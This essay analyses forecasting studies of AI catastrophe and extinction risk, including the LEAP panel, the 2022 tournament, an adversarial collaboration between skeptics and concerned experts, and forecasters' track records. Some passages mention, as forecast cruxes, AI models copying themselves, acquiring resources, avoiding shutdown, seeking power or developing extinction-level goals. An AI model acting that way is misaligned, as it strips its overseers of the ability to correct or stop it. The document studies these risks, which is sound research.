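"Expert" has a broader meaning in LEAP than in the researcher survey or the 2022 tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute gives the four types equal weight. The mix makes little difference on questions about AI progress, where only 7.8 percent of the comparisons between types of expert were statistically significant, not much more than the 5 percent expected by chance. It is less clear whether the same holds for questions about catastrophe.

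The institute looked for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and staff at leading AI companies. About 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists took part, or 7 percent, and others joined after panelists recommended them. The ESPAI's response rate was about twice as high, but participating required only 15 minutes, while LEAP involves a survey every month.

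Of the experts who answered the first wave, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited. The definition of such ties is broad and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. When Murphy and colleagues reduced this group's weight to 12 percent of the sample, the overall results hardly changed. This is better evidence against bias than was available for the 2022 tournament. But the check covered questions about AI's progress and use, and people with such ties probably differ from other experts more on catastrophe than on topics like electricity consumption.

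The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. For the public sample, the institute invited about 2,600 people who had taken part in its earlier research through CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid surveys. It chose people who had been especially engaged in projects lasting several weeks. Republicans over 50 and people with only a high-school education were scarce, so it recruited more of both. It then weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party.

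All three groups in LEAP read the same background information and explain their forecasts in writing. Nobody debates in teams, so the groups answer under much more similar conditions than in the 2022 tournament. In the first three waves, the median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. The public also wrote about a million words of explanation.

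The drawback is that the public sample may be unusual. Weighting can correct for too few Republicans, but not for too many people who enjoy long forecasting exercises. To check whether careless answers explain the public's views, Murphy and colleagues compared people who had forecast well in other studies with people who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

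A Pew Research Center survey (2025) allows a rough check on how typical LEAP's public group is. Pew asked US adults and AI experts how AI would affect the country over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected a positive effect, compared with 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women among the public. Pew asked for opinions rather than probabilities and does not appear to have asked about extinction.

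LEAP asked a question very similar to Pew's in spring 2026, and 42 percent of its public participants expected a positive effect, almost twice Pew's figure for men and more than three times its figure for women. The experts' answers were much closer, with LEAP's 57.5 percent falling between Pew's figures for male and female experts. Different answer options or the year between the surveys may explain part of the gap among the public, but LEAP's public participants probably view AI more favourably than Americans in general. If so, their estimates of the danger may be too low to represent the country.

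### The experts' forecasts of a catastrophe

In Wave 9, the survey on risk, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as usual as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

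| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the median by about 12 for 2030 and by five for the two later dates. The experts expected a much smaller effect on cybercrime. Their median forecast for losses Americans report to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, about one and a half times as much.

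These are forecasts of catastrophe, not extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If the same proportion held for LEAP's experts, their extinction medians would be about 0.5 percent with slow progress and 2.5 percent with rapid progress. This is a rough guess, because the studies questioned different experts and the proportion could depend on the speed of progress.

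When LEAP's experts assume rapid progress, their medians of 5 and 10 percent are close to the 5 and 12 percent that AI experts in the earlier tournament gave for the same dates with no assumption about speed. The tournament's AI experts may already have expected rapid progress. They may also have been more worried in general, since the organisers recruited them partly from circles concerned with existential risk.

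The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk of catastrophe in each person's forecasts. Among experts, the median share was 67 percent with rapid AI progress and about 30 percent with slow progress. With slow progress, an AI risk of 2 percent and a share of 30 percent imply a total risk of 6 to 7 percent, which leaves nearly 5 points for other causes. With rapid progress, the medians were 15 percent for all causes and 10 percent for AI, which also leaves about 5 points. As far as these medians can show, experts do not expect rapid AI progress to make the world much safer from war or disease.

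How much risk people attribute to AI depends partly on what they count as a cause. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others considered the main non-AI threats substantial dangers on their own. If an AI model helped somebody design a pathogen, for example, one person might count the resulting pandemic as an AI risk and another as a biological risk, even if they agreed on how likely it was.

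Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress increases the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

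### A smaller disaster

Wave 9 asked all three groups how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The medians are easiest to interpret next to the ones for extinction from 2022:

| Event | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (2022 tournament and public survey) | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |
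| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage caused by AI by 2050 (LEAP, 2026) | 35% | 62% | 70% |

The experts' median is between one and a half and two times the public's in both rows. The superforecasters go from the lowest estimate to the highest. The two rows come from different samples, almost four years apart, so some of this change might not be due to the size of the event.

The superforecasters' two answers are compatible. Fifty deaths is fewer than in many plane crashes, and AI has more than two decades to cause an event of that size. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon. Most of these are familiar kinds of disaster with a new cause, and superforecasters are used to estimating from the record of similar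 events. Extinction has no such record, and their median for it suggests they consider it very hard to cause.

A forecaster can even think that the first serious disaster would make extinction less likely, because governments would act after it. That forecaster could reasonably put the chance of 50 deaths at 70 percent and the chance of extinction below 1 percent.

The public's 35 percent is harder to explain. Some people may think of AI deliberately killing people and overlook a software error that shuts down a power grid. They may also expect AI to be less capable, or less widely used, than the other groups do. The superforecasters thought that if the event happened at all, there was a 50 percent chance it would happen by 2035. Combined with their 70 percent estimate, that gives about a 35 percent chance by 2035, the same chance the public gave for 2050.

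This result does not fit the usual picture that the public is more frightened of AI than specialists are. Polls on whether AI "will destroy humanity" would not reveal it, because they cover only the most extreme outcome. A person can answer "somewhat likely" on such a poll and still give a less extreme AI disaster a lower probability than a superforecaster would.

### How much the public expects from AI

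LEAP's public also expects AI to matter less in general. In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists divided 100 percent among levels of the Technological Richter Scale. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10, the highest, is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

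| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected level of AI's impact by 2040, summer 2025 | 7.18 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| The same question, spring 2026 | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Median year in which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The first two rows follow people who answered both times, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters raised their estimates the most over those nine months, and the public barely changed its estimates. So the gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

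The earlier waves had already shown the same difference in expectations. The public's medians implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71 percent of the forecasts the institute compared. For instance, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 12 percent.

The impact scale measures the size of AI's effect, good or bad, so someone who was sure that AI would kill everyone by 2040 would presumably choose the top level. The public's low average is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that extinction is likely and near, though a minority may believe this and others may expect extinction later.

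The public expects less harm from AI disasters than the experts do, but it also has a less positive view of AI. The reason may be how it expects AI to affect everyday abilities. Two thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39 percent expected it to make them worse at making difficult decisions. The experts were about as pessimistic about relationships, at 68 percent, but 73 percent of them thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49 percent of the public.

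### What happens when everyone assumes the same speed

Because the public expects slower progress, answers to a plain question about risk reflect disagreement about both how soon powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Asking for forecasts under a fixed scenario is meant to separate the two.

Suppose an expert and a member of the public agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it isn't. The expert thinks rapid progress is 40 percent likely, so their overall estimate is 5.2 percent. The other person thinks it is 10 percent likely, so their overall estimate is 2.8 percent. If asked only for the overall risk, the expert would seem nearly twice as worried, even though the two agree on the danger at either speed.

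A plain question can also hide a disagreement that a question about the rapid scenario would reveal. A third person also thinks rapid progress is only 10 percent likely, but puts the risk at 25 percent if it happens and 3 percent if it doesn't. The overall figure is again 5.2 percent, the same as the expert's, but this person's estimate for the rapid scenario is two and a half times as high.

The question about the smaller disaster had no scenario attached, at least as the institute reports it. The public's 35 percent may be low because people expect weaker AI, because they consider AI of any given strength less dangerous, or both. We can also infer little from it about what the public said about a catastrophe with rapid progress. If people have to assume very capable AI, their estimates could well rise above the experts'.

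For wave 10, on AI's benefits, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' median forecast of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 as 1.65 million with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. The public and the superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference between the scenarios was smaller. If they treated the catastrophe question the same way, their answers for slow and rapid progress would be closer together than the experts' 2 and 10 percent. This is only a small hint, though. People might easily think that speed matters less for malaria than for a catastrophe, since poverty and weak health systems also keep malaria deaths high.

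Forecasters who assume the same speed of progress up to 2030 can also disagree a lot about what comes later. Someone who assumes slow progress until then can still expect superhuman AI in 2040. Assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive this century, the median expert in Wave 8 expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. So the scenarios separate speed from danger fairly well in the forecasts for 2030, but much less well in those for 2100.

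### Was 23 percent a probability?

Combining the scenario forecasts into one overall forecast requires a probability for each scenario. LEAP's first wave seemed to provide these. The institute reported in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030, a 49 percent chance of moderate progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress.

Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the experts had answered a different question. The survey asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress that had occurred, so they were forecasting vote shares. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may give the candidate a 90 percent chance of winning, and nobody can work out the chance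 of winning from the expected vote share alone.

The vote share a forecaster expects can differ greatly from the probability they give the outcome. For example, a forecaster might expect 80 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 percent if it isn't. If they give rapid progress a 23 percent chance, the expected vote share is 0.23 × 80 + 0.77 × 20, or about 34 percent. An answer of 23 percent would imply that they give rapid progress only a 5 percent chance. The vote share and the probability are sure to match only if the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

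It is also unclear how many people noticed what the question asked. According to titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the text ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. Others probably did too, perhaps especially members of the public. Some of the answers may therefore be probabilities after all, but nobody can tell which.

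The institute corrected the working paper and the launch announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so a direct question could never be scored, whereas a vote can be counted and accurate forecasters rewarded. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that one question out of 18 doesn't undermine the rest, but suggests also asking for the plain probability, even if nobody can score it. That seems right, because readers mostly want to know what the experts believe. The institute partly did this in Wave 8, when it asked how probable it was that most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence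 exists.

Bouchard's original complaint was that the scenarios might push respondents towards higher expectations by calling so much progress "slow". Even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, while forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. None of the three scenarios has AI progress stopping. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, and that respondents could choose whichever scenario fitted best.

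The wording error does not affect the Wave 9 forecasts, because people gave the probability of a catastrophe, not a vote share. Bouchard's complaint about the scenarios does affect how to interpret the forecasts, because the 2 percent for slow progress is not an estimate for a world where AI stops improving.

The error does make it hard to calculate an overall forecast. If the 28, 49 and 23 percent were probabilities, and the risk with moderate progress were between 2 and 10 percent, the overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be between 4 and 8 percent. If experts really gave rapid progress only a 5 percent chance, the overall risk would be lower. But they answered in summer 2025 and have since raised their expectations of AI's impact, which would increase the estimate again.

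## What explains the differences that remain, and do they show who is right?

The best-studied difference that remains on matched questions is between AI experts and superforecasters. After the 2022 tournament, Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project to find out why the two groups disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the results.

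### Eight weeks of arguing about one question

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts. The concerned participants had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

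The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year (around a hundredth of today's) or a population below one million. This is somewhat broader than the tournament's extinction question. It is narrower than the ESPAI question, because a large and prosperous population that had permanently lost control to AI wouldn't count.

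The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The discussion only partly explains that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The institute picked people who disagreed strongly, so these medians don't show how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general. The concerned group's 20 percent is almost seven times the median of the tournament's AI experts. But the project is useful for studying the causes of the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main cause. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 did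 not. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, though, and Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether fewer people, working together in person and for longer, would make more progress.

### Very little that happens by 2030 would settle it

The organisers asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and would change people's estimates a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how informative the better ones were. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25 percent and thinks some reassuring event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, must still be 25 percent, because someone who expected to become less worried on balance should already be less worried.

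One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. The skeptics gave such a finding roughly a 1 percent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to about 1 percent. The concerned group would be reassured if AI progressed for years without such a finding.

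Otherwise, the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The questions most likely to change the concerned participants' views were about alignment research and whether major powers would go to war, which might set off a rush of investment in AI. For the skeptics, they were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Learning about AI's near-term effects on the economy or its progress in many capabilities would have done less to change either group's views, although people often argue about these topics.

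### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

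Given the first row, the second is surprising. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, the skeptics' medians imply about a 0.13 percent chance that such AI would lead to one by 2100, and the concerned group's imply about a 23 percent chance. So the two groups disagree almost entirely about what happens once such AI exists.

Part of the disagreement is about speed. The skeptics expect AI to take charge four centuries later than the concerned group does. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Karger suspects the groups also imagined rather different systems when they read the same definition.

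The rest of the disagreement is about how dangerous very capable AI would be. The groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

The agreement in the last row is harder to interpret because the question covered a much longer period and, besides extinction, included much milder outcomes such as the loss of half the population or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the skeptics spread their risk more evenly over the thousand years. But at a constant yearly rate, a 30 percent risk over 1,000 years would give about 2.7 percent by 2100, more than 20 times the skeptics' 0.12 percent. The skeptics must therefore expect much less danger in this century than in later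 ones, or most of their 30 percent must refer to outcomes far short of extinction.

Many of the skeptics still considered the risk worryingly high. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

### Which precedents count

Some of the disagreement was about how to think about the future. The skeptics tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the disappearance of large mammals from most continents after humans came. Both groups argued from precedent, and we can't tell from history which precedent applies to AI.

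The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The usual objection is that the uncertainty multiplies, but this arithmetic can favour either side, depending on whether extinction or survival requires several things to happen. If extinction requires five things and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the risk is 33 percent. If survival requires five such things, the risk is 67 percent. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the first point in the concerned group's own account of its position was that survival requires many things to go right.

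Another reader thought the concerned group favored theory because its position required it. AI has never come close to killing everybody, so anyone who predicts that it will has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a skeptic can point to the record. A third reader accepted this but did not think it helped the concerned group. He wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably not an exception. He added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, their work is among the most important in history.

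The fact that the skeptics didn't change their minds is some evidence against the concerned group's arguments, but the institute had recruited them because they were skeptical. The evidence would be stronger if people with good forecasting records and no prior opinion had heard both sides and given estimates near 0.1 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. They think this is probably because people expect their peers to react to new evidence, rather than because they want to fit in, but they couldn't separate the two explanations. Personality might also play a part. The skeptics spent more time on each question and met deadlines more often, and some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences, but neither group took a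 personality test.

### Who has been right so far?

A natural way to choose between the groups is to see whose other forecasts came true. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, and four of those concerned AI's results on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how probable each group had thought the results that AI achieved:

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
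|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The experts' probabilities were two to four times the superforecasters' on every row. The four results are far from independent, because a general improvement in language models drove all of them. The evidence for the experts' view of AI progress might therefore be closer to the ratio from a single row than to the 65 to 1 or so that multiplying all four ratios would give if the results were independent.

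Superforecasters came closer than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the differences in accuracy between groups were small and not statistically significant.

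Two accounts of earlier forecasting contests also find that AI progress outpaced the forecasts, but they disagree about who underestimated it more. From 2021 to 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, collected forecasts of scores on MATH, MMLU and other benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins and were still doing so in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

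*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the most recent comparison and covers the 18 months to October 2026. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, that AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists forecast a lower score, and AI reached 94 percent in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

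AI researchers have also made some very large errors. Todd cites the ESPAI's December 2024 round, at least some of which is now public. The median researcher in that round expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow.

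People who expected extremely fast progress have erred in the other direction, though by less. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence, both in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

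### Why a good record on benchmarks says little about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried, so their accuracy gives no reason to favor either the higher or the lower estimates.

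Checking forecasts for years like 2025 gives little evidence of who is right about 2100, partly because worried and unworried people hardly disagreed about the near future. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-run questions on which their medians were far apart.

The adversarial collaboration suggests another reason. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work this century, so its winning a mathematics medal earlier than forecast is weak evidence about the points they disputed. A forecaster might have greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and still be right that an advanced AI would struggle to kill everyone.

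Capabilities can also advance much faster than their effects on the world. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and that they were right. One can therefore cite the past 18 months in support of both the superforecasters' view that societies change slowly and the experts' view that AI changes fast. Karger says that thousands of economists still disagree about why some countries grew in the past, and that forecasting AI's effects on society over decades is harder.

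The benchmark results weaken one argument for low estimates, that powerful AI is probably a long way off. Superforecasters who relied on that argument should have become more worried since 2022. They might still be less worried than the experts, because when the institute asked both groups to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was six times the superforecasters'.

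Questions that resolve in 2030 will be a little more informative. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The tournament's experts put the chance at 9 percent and its superforecasters at 1 percent. A question about harm would be a better test than one about ability. In LEAP's Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would first cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, assuming this happens by 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by each group's estimate that it will happen by 2050 gives an overall chance by 2031 of about 16 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters. These forecasts are so close that the outcome will barely help show which group is right.

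### Does it help to know what other people think?

Some evidence favours the lower estimates. In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk from AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the same pattern for catastrophe and extinction from all causes. Hadshar notes that people with this skill tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, though it is unclear whether that extends to long-range ones.

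One objection is that the measure may reward conformity, because people often assume that others think much as they do. A participant who believes the risk is 0.4 percent and guesses that superforecasters agree will score well without any insight into their views, while one who believes it is 20 percent and also guesses that they agree will score badly. This would explain why the worried participants tended to overestimate how worried others were.

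Conformity can't be the whole explanation. The median forecast for AI extinction among the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure was less than a quarter of the median among all superforecasters. If the best fifth had scored well only because their opinions were typical, the two medians should have been about the same.

But the later accuracy results weaken this reason for trusting the lower estimates. If participants who were good at predicting other people gave low estimates because they were better forecasters in general, those with the most accurate short-run forecasts should have given low estimates too. The institute found no such pattern.

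Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation for the worried participants' forecasts, which were extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. People would produce this pattern if they looked for evidence that confirms their beliefs and felt freer to do so when they wouldn't live to see their forecasts proved wrong. This explanation is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if these participants simply thought that the danger begins with systems that don't exist yet. Superforecasters who gave tiny probabilities for 2100 also had just as little risk of being embarrassed by the result in their lifetime.

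Karger warns against settling on a number between the two groups' forecasts, even though neither group is clearly more reliable, because the truth may lie outside that range. Both groups may be too high if people handle small probabilities badly, and the experts' median may be too low if the most worried experts stayed away from the tournament. He suggests trying both numbers in any decision that depends on them. When the economist Matt Clancy studied whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers, his results depended heavily on whose forecasts he used. Karger takes a case like that as a reason to be less confident in the conclusion.

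### Why the public answers differently

Much less is known about the public's reasons. The graduates who took the 2022 survey did not have to explain their answers. LEAP's public participants do, and Murphy and colleagues analyse 1.7 million words of explanations from the panel, but mainly sort them into reasons for expecting fast or slow progress. The institute's account of Wave 9 reports what "forecasters" argued without separating the public from the others. So the public participants have written down why they gave a deadly or very costly AI disaster a lower probability than the other groups did, but the institute doesn't appear to have published their reasons separately.

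It is well documented that the public expects slower AI progress. This may explain why the public gives a lower chance of disaster, since people who expect weaker AI should expect fewer disasters, but the link is conjecture and the three groups' answers only partly support it. Superforecasters expect AI to handle long software tasks soonest, followed by experts and then the public, and the groups' estimates of the chance of disaster follow the same order, from highest to lowest. But experts expect AI to have a larger overall impact by 2040 than superforecasters do, and they still think a disaster is less likely.

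The idea that the public thinks of deliberate killing by AI and overlooks accidents is also a guess. The institute could check it fairly easily by counting how often each group's explanations mention accidents, cyberattacks and deliberate action by an AI.

The public's 2022 estimate of a 2 percent chance of extinction fell sharply when the answer format changed, so many respondents probably had no settled estimate. If so, there may be no underlying reasons that explain why their number differs from the experts' 3 percent. Interviewing a few dozen people as they work out their answers would show whether this is true, but no such study seems to have been published.
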